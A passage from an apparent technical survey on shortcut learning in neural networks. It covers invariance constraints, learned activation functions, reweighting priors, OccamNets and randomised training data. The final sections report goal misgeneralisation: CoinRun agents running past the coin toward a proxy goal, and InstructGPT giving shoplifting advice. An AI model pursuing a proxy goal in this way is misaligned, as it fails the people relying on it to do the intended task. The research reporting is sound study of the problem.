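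Even full convolution only partly removes a network's sensitivity to position. The blocks in the test stood on black, which matches the zeros outside the image. In a photograph, the frame shows up as an edge, and a filter can respond to an object at a certain distance from that edge. Many networks also keep only every second response, so a shift of one pixel changes which responses they keep. When Kayhan and van Gemert shifted ordinary photographs, ResNet-18 gave the same answer in 86.4 per cent of cases without full convolution and 88.4 per cent with it. Some of the remaining changes may be due to objects entering or leaving the frame, but the network is clearly still short of exact invariance to shifts.

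### What a watertight constraint requires

A constraint makes a shortcut impossible to learn only if the invariance holds through every operation between input and output, including those at the borders. The set of transformations must also cover every way the cue can vary, and the rest of the input must not reveal the cue.

Two practical checks can reveal whether an architecture leaks a cue it is meant to block. One is to give the network random parameters, transform an input in a way that should not affect the output, and see whether the output changes by more than rounding error. The other is to train the network to predict the cue itself, as Kayhan and van Gemert did. If the network beats chance on new examples, there is a leak. Only a proof can rule out a leak, because training may fail to find one that exists.

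Some constraints are easy to prove. Let R turn a square image by 90 degrees, and average any network f over the four possible turns:

F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)].

Replacing x with Rx only changes the order of the four terms, since R⁴x = x. F is therefore invariant to quarter-turns whatever the parameters of f, although it takes four times as much computation as f. An average over all angles would need infinitely many terms. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe an alternative called canonicalisation, which first turns every input to a standard pose. The invariance is exact when that pose is well defined. But for an almost perfect sphere with one tiny dent, moving the dent can abruptly change the standard pose, and with it the prediction.

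### Withholding part of the input

A simpler constraint is to keep the cue out of the input. If the network never receives the corner of an X-ray, it cannot use a marker in that corner, whatever its parameters. The crop has to come before the first layer because, as Kayhan and van Gemert point out, a region cut from a later layer can still carry information about where it was in the image.

Hiding a cue from a model may not work, because other parts of the input may reveal the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that preferred men because it had learned from past decisions. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. The pneumonia scans had the same problem, since most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

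Designers can test for such substitutes by training a second model to predict the cue from what remains. They should do this separately for each group of examples with the same correct answer. Otherwise, the second model could predict the hospital just by recognising pneumonia, which was more common at one of the two, and the test would falsely indicate a leak.

### Splitting the internal representation

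When the cue is spread throughout the input, designers can try to separate it inside the network. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers z and divides the list into a task part, z₁, and a nuisance part, z₂. One classifier predicts the disease from z₁ alone, and another predicts the unwanted cue from z₂ alone. Training minimises

½ (disease loss + cue loss) + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts and λ sets its weight.

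Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions of this design on three datasets:

- In Morpho-MNIST, the task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the unwanted cue was thin or thick writing.
- In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex.
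- In a set of retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The cue was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail.

In training, the cue matched the label in 95 per cent of the images. The most demanding test reversed this, so 95 per cent of the images had combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the AUC on the reversed tests. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the numbers used to detect fluid; guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Rebalancing means repeating images with rare combinations until the cue no longer predicts the label.

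| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69 |
| Split, maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82 |
| Split, distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76 |
| Split, distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54 |
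| Split, mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

Adversarial training keeps the representation whole. It trains a classifier to find the cue in z and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail. The last three rows use two measures of dependence that are zero only when z₁ and z₂ are independent. Maximum mean discrepancy, as the study applied it, compares the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂. If the two were identical, they would score about zero despite being completely dependent, which may be why the maximum mean discrepancy version did so poorly.

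The split with distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. One likely reason is that the label and the cue agreed in 95 per cent of the training images. Two parts that predicted them accurately therefore had to be dependent, so the penalty on dependence worked against accuracy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information version succeeded without rebalancing, although it took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

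On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was about as accurate as the best splits. The splits removed more of the cue from z₁, and on the retinal scans they were also more accurate. Although the disease classifier cannot read z₂, it could still learn the shortcut from z₁, because the encoder computes z₁ from the whole image and only a penalty discourages it from encoding the patient's sex there. The method also needs a label for the cue on the training images, and the benchmark tested only one known cue at a time.

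### The case for hard constraints

The argument for building a constraint into the architecture has three premises:

1. The designers know what the shortcut is.
2. They can describe its cue as a transformation or as a region of the input.
3. The task never needs the cue.
4. So they can choose an architecture that cannot use the cue, and the intended solution loses nothing.

When its assumptions hold, an architectural constraint prevents the shortcut even if the cue matches the label in every training example. It can also improve accuracy when training data is limited. Kayhan and van Gemert found that with 50 training images for each of 1,000 classes, full convolution raised a network's accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 per cent, although the difference largely disappeared with the full dataset.

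The pneumonia study is a problem for the first premise, because the researchers discovered the hospital cue by examining a network they had already trained. A constraint also removes only the shortcut it was designed for, so a network that cannot use position may still count white pixels.

The second premise fails for many familiar shortcuts. No simple transformation turns a scan from one hospital into the scan that another hospital would have made of the same patient. A transformation that replaced the grass behind a cow in a photograph would first have to find the cow's outline, which is much of the task that the network is supposed to learn.

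Position is a counterexample to the third premise. Kayhan and van Gemert note that photographs tend to have the sky at the top and sofas at the bottom, and say a network should use location where it really distinguishes the classes. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), networks without zero padding were much worse at labelling every pixel of an image and at finding its most noticeable object. Removing the padding also changes a network in other ways, so lost position information may not explain the whole drop.

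Choosing too large a set of transformations can make a task impossible, however much training data the network gets. A network that is invariant to all rotations cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Designers can build rotational symmetry into a network that predicts how objects fall only if they supply the direction of gravity as an input and rotate it with the scene.

### The bitter lesson

Even when all three premises hold, a constraint may not be worth building. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have eventually beaten methods that contain human knowledge. Researchers design for the computers they have, but computation later becomes vastly cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first and then holds progress back, partly because it complicates a system and makes it harder to scale. Sutton's examples include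 chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search and self-play overtook human strategy about 20 years later. He explicitly lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

Applied to shortcuts, the argument is that a constraint prevents a mistake that a small network would make but a larger one, trained on broader data, would not. In the larger network, the constraint only limits what can be learned. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, found that they did not need built-in rotational symmetry and left it out to simplify the design.

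Sutton's own example from vision is less clear-cut. He says modern networks discarded hand-designed features but kept convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are also built-in knowledge. Computation also cannot determine which feature a network should use when two, such as position and shape, predict the label equally well in the training data. That takes examples in which position varies, which designers often supply through augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the data. Designers still choose the transformations, so their knowledge enters through the data rather than the architecture.

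Several experiments have compared these options as computation grows. They measure accuracy on tasks with a known symmetry, and do not include a cue that predicts the label in training but later stops predicting it. They therefore show how much a constraint raises or lowers accuracy, which is Sutton's question, but not how well it blocks a shortcut.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. One was a standard transformer, and the other had built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. With C as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the best achievable loss was about

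1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard network and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's. If extrapolated, the two curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations, as Sutton would predict, but the exponents are too uncertain to extrapolate that far. The comparison also counts theoretical operations, and models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. When data were scarce, augmentation made the standard network as data-efficient as the equivariant one if training made thousands of passes through the data.

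A larger advantage appears in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), which used 34 million examples to train networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Using ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 28 per cent for a network without built-in rotational symmetry, and by about 60 per cent for the best equivariant network. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not make the first network's loss fall faster as computation increased.

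Symmetry alone cannot explain that gap. The study's three architectures with built-in rotational symmetry had scaling exponents ranging from 0.173 to 0.403, while the unconstrained network's was 0.142. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how richly the better networks represent geometry. The unconstrained network was also a basic design. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger unconstrained network, based on transformers, for similar predictions. With large datasets, it could be faster and more accurate than constrained models, though it often needed more passes through the data.

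Bigi and colleagues removed the constraint for rotation, leaving the network to learn it from data, but kept the constraints for shifts and reordering. They based this choice on an estimate of how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry, if the copies had to be about 0.1 ångströms apart. Rotations of a neighbourhood with a radius of 4 ångströms would take 4π(4)² / (0.1)², or about 20,000 copies, which is feasible when a large dataset already contains similar structures at many angles. Shifts within a small repeating crystal cell would take about a million copies, and shifts in open space infinitely many. Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30!, or about 3 × 10³² copies.

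These counts are sometimes too pessimistic, because they assume that a network has to cover the possibilities one by one. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026), small transformers learned to classify three-dimensional shapes regardless of shifts, rotations or changes of size from a modest number of copies. This invariance also extended, less perfectly, to larger transformations than any in training. Combinations of these transformations were harder to learn, and transformations that distort angles remained difficult even with many copies.

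Building symmetry into a network sometimes reduces the computation it needs. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) reports that large image networks with built-in mirror symmetry used half the arithmetic of ordinary ones and matched or beat them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. *Quick ViTs* (2025) extends the approach to rotations and reflections, using linear layers that need 5.33 times fewer operations, with no loss of accuracy.

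A symmetry learned from data is only approximate, so the model may still depend somewhat on the cue, and later training on data in which the cue predicts the label could strengthen that dependence. An architectural constraint that fully blocks the cue prevents both for as long as the architecture stays the same.

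## Architectures that make a shortcut less attractive to learn

When a shortcut does not meet the conditions for a hard constraint, designers can try a soft bias, which is an architecture that can still represent the shortcut but makes another rule easier to learn.

Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the rule f. A hard constraint makes P(shortcut) zero, while a soft bias only lowers the ratio P(shortcut) / P(intended solution). The ratio only roughly predicts which rule training will produce, because gradient descent does not draw parameters at random. A network with a soft bias can still learn the shortcut if the shortcut lowers the loss on the training data enough.

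### Activation functions and simplicity

Each hidden unit in a network computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear activation function φ. Without φ, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The usual choices are the ReLU, φ(u) = max(0, u), and a smooth variant called the GELU.

The choice of activation function affects how simple a network's functions tend to be, even before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random parameters and measured how rapidly their outputs varied across the input space. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed smooth, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

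Part of the reason is that a ReLU satisfies φ(αu) = αφ(u) for any positive α, so larger weights stretch a unit's output without changing its shape. By contrast, tanh(αu) is almost a straight line over the usual range of u when α is small and almost a step when α is large.

Changing a single number, α, was enough to shift a network from one cue to another. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted the label, which was a number. With a small α, networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations relied on the colour. They used the digit best at an intermediate α, and above that their accuracy on the digit fell again. Finding the right value of α required test images in which only one of the two cues was informative.

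### Learning the activation function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced the choice among standard functions with a search over almost any shape. Their method works as follows:

1. Write the activation function as a spline: about 50 points, evenly spaced between u = −5 and u = 5 and joined by straight lines. The heights of the points are the adjustable numbers, ψ.
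2. Give the network new random weights θ, and draw a new training set and validation set from the available data.
3. In the inner loop, train θ on the training set while ψ stays fixed.
4. In the outer loop, measure the trained network's loss on the validation set and move ψ a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Return to step 2, with slightly longer training in the inner loop each time, and stop when validation performance gets worse.

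If θ(ψ) stands for the weights that the inner loop produces with activation ψ, the outer loop looks for the ψ that minimises

L_validation(θ(ψ), ψ).

The gradient must include ψ's effect on the weights, so the method traces that effect back through the last few inner steps, typically five. Each round uses new random weights to keep the activation from fitting one particular network. Once the search ends, the researchers freeze ψ and train a new network in the usual way.

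The researchers tested the method on collages of a digit and a photograph, as Shah and colleagues had done, but with ten classes instead of two. In the training images, both halves indicated the class. The network had one hidden layer of 32 units. They tuned one activation function on validation images in which only the photograph indicated the class, and another on images in which only the digit did.

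With a ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was 10 per cent, which is chance, when only the photograph was informative. The learned activations steered the network towards whichever half of the collage the researchers had tuned them for, although the training images were the same. This effect was slightly clearer when the researchers also limited the size of the weights, and less clear on collages that paired the digits with photographs of house numbers.

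The method could favour the photograph only because the validation images already separated the two cues and so showed which one was intended. The 50 numbers carry that information into later training. A team with such images could also add them to the training set. A learned activation would be more useful if it also worked on tasks that lack such images, but the evidence on transfer is mixed. When networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, an activation tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs raised accuracy on those photographs from 16.1 to 22.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy on MNIST digits from 76.7 to 57.6 per cent.

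The effect also faded with training, and even with the activation tuned for photographs, the network eventually relied mainly on the digit. The reported accuracies therefore depend on stopping training early, at the step with the best validation accuracy, which uses the validation images a second time. Even then, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone.

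The simplicity bias that leads to the shortcut on the collages suits ordinary photographs well, so removing it altogether would hurt performance on them. On ordinary image classification, learned activations were barely better than the ReLU, and a search that started from the ReLU ended close to the GELU.

### Does the simplicity bias belong to gradient descent?

Teney and colleagues conclude from their 2025 experiments that the simplicity bias comes from architecture choices and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. Untrained networks already show the bias, and on the collages a new activation function changed which cue the network relied on, with the same optimiser. In the *Neural Redshift* experiments, when the architecture favoured simple functions, gradient descent did not end at a complex function even when it started from one.

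The strongest evidence that gradient descent plays a role is a proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The proof concerns inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ, and neither number is informative alone. The third number, x₃, is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

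A two-layer ReLU network provably learns the shortcut x₃ first, and exponentially fast. The large margins on most examples then slow further learning, which keeps the product x₁x₂ suppressed. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the shortcut holds and zero where it misleads. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the product if the shortcut were absent. When λ stays constant, preliminary simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the product too, but in separate units and without forgetting the shortcut.

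The proof concerns ReLU networks, and the ReLU matters because it is the sum of a linear term and an absolute-value term, max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2. The linear term picks up x₃ from the first step. Only the absolute-value term responds to the product of x₁ and x₂, and it responds weakly at first because the gradient for each input's weight is proportional to the other input's weight, which is initially small.

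If the ReLU were replaced with |u|, LaBonte and Muthukumar's network would give the same output for x and −x, because it has no bias terms. It could not follow x₃, which changes sign between the two inputs, but it could still compute the label, which equals ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|). In this problem, the ReLU gives x₃ an initial advantage, which gradient descent amplifies.

Two further results suggest that the architecture is not solely responsible for simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues found the same extreme bias across several architectures, optimisers and activation functions, so changing the activation function does not necessarily remove it. The collage network gradually returned to relying on the digit while its activation function stayed fixed, which a fixed property of the architecture cannot explain alone. Teney and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their results do not invalidate earlier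 work on the biases of gradient descent. The evidence fits a bias that arises from the architecture and the training process together, and that designers can weaken by changing either one.

### Tuned activations in transformers

Two papers from 2026 extend the method to transformers. In the July paper, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the GELU and the softmax, which turns attention scores into attention weights, with splines. They tuned the splines on a held-out part of the training data, for example a fifth. They also trained several networks in parallel with the same splines, which kept the splines from fitting one network's weights.

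The tuned transformers learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast as standard ones. But few of the benefits carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer. The gains on text and computer code were small.

The experiment closest to shortcut learning was on copying. A standard transformer that learns to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols fails on much longer ones. The researchers started from a variant that does somewhat better, trained its weights on lengths 2 to 10 and tuned its splines on lengths 2 to 15. This raised accuracy on longer sequences but did not fully solve the problem. As with the collages, the tuning data differed from the training data in the respect that mattered, which here was sequence length.

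*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, by Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), covers more than 6,000 language models with 40 to 120 million parameters. The researchers tuned two splines of 64 values each, one for the attention layers and one for the layers between them. The splines improved results on all seven datasets of text, code and mathematics, but the gains were often specific to one domain. For example, splines tuned on mathematics did worse than standard activations on language and code.

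One of their tests also bears on where the bias comes from. They trained only the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each word or symbol, and left the other layers with their random weights. Accuracy on mathematics questions was 22.3 per cent with standard activations and 39.5 per cent with tuned ones. The right activation function evidently makes layers more useful for a task even before they are trained.

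Neither paper tests whether tuned splines reduce reliance on a shortcut. The November version dropped the held-out data, so the splines and the weights were both trained to lower the same loss. That worked for language modelling, but it removes the step that could provide information about the intended cue. If a shortcut lowers the training loss, splines tuned this way could favour it.

*Rethinking Activation Functions* (Peng, Zheng and Liu, 2026) found that activation functions with mostly positive outputs, such as the ReLU, speed up early learning but lead to a higher final loss. Since networks often learn shortcuts early, this property could also affect shortcut learning.

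### The "too good to be true" prior

Steering a network away from simple rules makes sense only if those rules are probably wrong. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* that simple rules for hard problems usually are wrong. Evolution took millions of years to produce good vision, and engineers have worked on it for decades, so a trivial rule that seems to solve a vision task is probably a shortcut.

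They used this belief to design a training procedure with two networks. The smaller network has a single convolutional layer with four filters and no nonlinear activation, followed by a classification layer, so it can learn little beyond superficial cues.

1. Train the small network on the data.
2. For each training image, take the probability p that the small network assigns to the correct label, and set the image's weight to w = 1 − p.
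3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch.
4. Train the large network, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

If the small network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on one image and 0.60 on another, the images get weights of 0.05 and 0.40, so the second counts eight times as much as the first. Just Train Twice also reweights examples using a first model, but it limits how long that model trains rather than its capacity.

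The researchers tested the procedure on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added a cue to 30 per cent of the training images in each class, either a three-pixel line (red for one class, blue for the other) or a faint noise pattern. After ordinary training, the large network did very well when the cue matched the class and badly when the researchers swapped the cues. After weighted training, its accuracy was similarly high whether the cue matched the class, was absent or pointed to the wrong class.

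The small network's limited capacity was essential. When the cue was a coloured line, a simple classifier given only the weights from the small network could tell whether an image contained the cue 91.5 per cent of the time. With weights from a large network, its accuracy was 70.0 per cent, which it could have reached by always answering "no cue", since 70 per cent of the images had none.

The procedure also needs training images without the cue. If every image contained it, the small network would be about equally confident on all of them. Step 3 would then cancel the common factor, and the large network would be trained as usual.

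Dagaev and colleagues also propose using the small network to detect shortcuts. If it does nearly as well as a large one, the data may contain a shortcut. On digits whose colour indicated the class, the small network scored 97.0 per cent and the large one 99.9 per cent. But their scores were also fairly close on ordinary digits with no colour cue, at 90.8 and 99.6 per cent, so a small gap may just mean that the task is easy.

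The main objection to the prior is that the easy rule is sometimes right. A machine that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones should use colour. Even in a hard task, some examples are easy for good reasons, and the procedure gives them less weight too. There are signs of this in the CIFAR-10 results, where the weighting helped less on pairs of classes that the large network already told apart easily. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that for pairs such as frogs and ships, the small network had learned something about the objects themselves, so its weights suppressed useful images. They acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees the right size for the small network.

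*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) argues that the usual preference for simple functions improves generalisation only if simple functions describe the data. Designers can use a prior against simple functions without knowing what the shortcut is, but they need to know that the task is too hard for a simple rule.

### Networks that start simple

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) introduces networks that favour the simplest rule that works for each image, meaning one that uses few layers and few locations in the image. On this view, a network that combines a digit's colour, the background texture and the neighbouring letters follows a more complex rule than one that uses only the digit's shape.

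An OccamNet is an ordinary image network with exits at several depths. Each exit scores every class at every location and averages each class's scores across locations. A penalty pushes the class scores towards being equal at locations with little evidence for the correct class, so fewer locations influence the answer. A gate at each exit estimates the probability that the exit's answer is correct, and the network stops there if that probability is at least 0.5.

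During training, each exit after the first weights an image's loss by 1 − g + 0.1, where g comes from the preceding gate. Deeper exits therefore concentrate on the images that shallower ones get wrong. The researchers train the first exit to exaggerate its reliance on easy images and use it only to set these weights, not to give answers.

In both OccamNets and the design of Dagaev and colleagues, the weighting makes the deeper network learn less from images that a shallower one can handle. Dagaev and colleagues discard the small network after training, whereas an OccamNet uses the shallower network's answer whenever the gate accepts it.

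The researchers tested the design on three datasets. In Biased MNIST, six cues, including the digit's colour and size, each match the class in 95 per cent of the training images. COCO-on-Places puts objects on backgrounds that usually match their class. BAR shows actions such as climbing, in settings that differ between the training and test images. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on test images that break the link between cue and class. The last three rows are for versions of the OccamNet with one part changed, which the researchers ran on only two of the datasets.

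| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 51.3 |
| OccamNet | 65.0 | 43.4 | 52.6 |
| Single exit at the end | 35.9 | 35.0 | – |
| No penalty on locations | 48.2 | 37.1 | – |
| Equal weights for all images | 66.3 | 40.8 | – |

The improvement on the first two datasets came mainly from the early exits and the penalty on locations, while the weighting helped on only one of the two datasets. The gain on BAR is smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy on COCO-on-Places images with the usual backgrounds fell only slightly, from 84.9 to 84.0 per cent. As with the learned activations, however, the researchers chose the settings for the first two datasets using validation images in which the cues did not predict the class.

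The design worked much better against some cues than others. On Biased MNIST, the standard network scored 46.7 per cent when the neighbouring letter was the one that usually accompanied the digit and 35.7 per cent when it was not. The OccamNet scored 64.7 and 65.1 per cent. But its accuracy dropped from 96.3 to 61.5 per cent when the digit's colour was unusual for its class. This is probably because the letters occupy other parts of the image, so a network that uses fewer locations can ignore them, whereas the colour is on the digit itself.

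The two biases conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of simplicity and different cues. An OccamNet might well fail on the coloured line used by Dagaev and colleagues, because a shallow exit could detect it at a single location. Neither bias works against all shortcuts.

### Can a fix be confined to one layer?

Some remedies change only part of a network, for example by freezing the early layers or retraining the last one. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether a shortcut is confined to one part of a network. They divided each of four image architectures into six blocks and trained the networks on clean data, where the shortcut cue was unrelated to the class, and on skewed data, where it nearly always indicated the class.

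In one test, the cue was a handwritten digit, blended strongly into the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph as a watermark. ResNet-18's error rate on clean test images was 4.3 per cent after training on clean data and 25.3 per cent after training on skewed data. The researchers then trained networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from skewed data, and measured how much of the extra error remained.

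No single block was responsible for all of the extra error. Taking one block from the clean network and training the others around it on skewed data reduced the extra error by at most 76 per cent, and usually by much less. For most architectures, the reductions from individual blocks added up to well over 100 per cent, so the blocks' effects overlap. Broadly, earlier blocks made the shortcut's cue available, and later blocks lost information about the intended cue.

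A last layer trained on clean data helps much more when it adapts to the earlier blocks than when they adapt to it. Taking the last layer from the clean network and training the rest on skewed data removed no more than about 4 per cent of the extra error in the watermark test. When the last layer instead learned from clean data while the earlier blocks learned from skewed data, between 67 and 88 per cent of the extra error disappeared across the three datasets. The earlier blocks had evidently kept much of the information about the intended cue. Retraining the last layer can therefore remove much of the extra error, though not all of it, and it requires clean data.

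Among the other layers, the best place to intervene varies. Networks encoded the watermark mostly in their early and middle blocks, but in CelebA, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, more than half of the encoding was in the block just before the final layer. The dataset and architecture together explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in where encoding happened. These measurements helped predict whether freezing blocks or changing their learning rates would reduce the shortcut, but not whether changing their weight decay would. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that such fixes have to be designed for a particular dataset and architecture.

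An activation function shared by every layer removes the need to choose a layer. But the collage experiment used a network with only one hidden layer, so it is still unclear whether a learned activation can steer a deep network away from a shortcut.

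## Training data in which the shortcut is only noise

When designers cannot keep a cue away from a network, they can sometimes choose training data in which the cue does not predict the label. In the stars-and-moons task, for example, if either shape could have appeared anywhere in the training images, a position rule would have been right only about half the time, and even the fully connected network would have needed another cue to do better.

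### Three meanings of noise

Adding noise to training data can mean randomising a cue, corrupting the input or mislabelling some examples. The first two can weaken a shortcut, but mislabelling cannot, and it makes it harder for training to separate the shortcut from the intended solution.

A randomised cue is one whose value the designers draw independently of the correct answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts this formally for robot vision. An image o(x, e) shows relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. A simulator draws x and e independently, and training minimises the average over both of

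ℓ(f(o(x, e)), y).

If the label y is independent of e, the texture carries no information about the answer, so the loss favours predictions that ignore it. The network can still detect the texture, but using it does not improve its predictions.

Corrupting the input, for example by blurring away texture, makes the shortcut cue hard to read, but the intended cue is often in the same pixels. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape survived various filters on 800 photographs, with 1 meaning no loss. A box blur reduced the texture score to 0.19, but it also reduced the shape score to 0.36. An edge-preserving smoothing filter kept 0.80 of the shape, but also 0.52 of the texture. They used the filters to test networks rather than to train them, but training images would lose the same information.

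*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches in a small experiment. The researchers trained a network to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy was 40.3 per cent, worse than guessing. Converting the training images to grey raised this to 70.9 per cent. The gain may have been limited because grey images can still be bright or dark. The researchers' own method reached 84.4 per cent by passing each image through a convolutional layer whose random weights change at every training step, so the same dog appears in many colours and textures.

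### How much randomisation is enough?

Suppose a cue has two equally likely values and designers randomise it in a fraction α of the training examples. The random value matches the label by chance in half of those examples, so the shortcut is wrong on α/2 of the data, or 1 per cent when α is 2 per cent. If the cue has k equally likely values, the error rate is α(1 − 1/k), which is close to α when k is large.

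One per cent sounds small, and in terms of loss it is. A rule that uses only the cue does best by giving a probability of 0.99 to the label that the cue indicates. Its log-loss is then

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056,

compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for guessing. The shortcut alone achieves about 92 per cent of the possible improvement, and the remaining 0.056 is the whole incentive to learn the intended cue. Training may tolerate a loss of that size if it stops early, or if the intended cue is hard to learn.

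The number of distinguishing examples matters as well as their share. With α at 2 per cent, the shortcut fails on about ten of 1,000 training examples, which a large network can memorise, but on about 10,000 of a million. Puli and colleagues' linear model kept relying on a shortcut that was wrong on a tenth of its 1,000 examples, equivalent to an α of 20 per cent. Memorising is much less useful when a simulator keeps producing new examples.

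Label errors further reduce the incentive to learn the intended solution. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 1 per cent of examples, the intended solution disagrees with the labels 5 per cent of the time and the shortcut 5.9 per cent. Errors do more damage when they fall mainly on the examples where the two rules give different answers. If half of those examples are mislabelled, they favour neither rule.

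Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it had learned to be informative because most of its training questions were innocuous. But one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for answering harmful questions were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer. The data may therefore have given no clear signal about how to respond to harmful questions.

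### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and training strengthens the choices that lead to reward. A shortcut in this setting can be a proxy goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

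A program generated the training levels, so their layouts and hazards already varied. This variety taught the agent to handle obstacles but could not teach it to seek the coin, because running right always led to it. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. The α/2 formula does not apply exactly, because the coin could be in many places. An agent that always ran right would miss most of the moved coins and hit some by accident.

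"Run right" was only one of several possible proxies. To distinguish it from "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy from the same levels. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

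Shah and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the failure with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was mostly collecting coins by accident. They then trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. These agents also found coins in the other 80 per cent, where none had appeared during training.

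Other fixes do not explicitly randomise anything. In another of their games, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. When trained on 25-step episodes, which almost always contained monsters, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes included time after the monsters were gone, and the agent learned to switch to apples.

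Goal misgeneralisation can also come from a few examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. Asking a question first fitted every example, and when Gopher was given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

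### When randomisation leaves the cue useful

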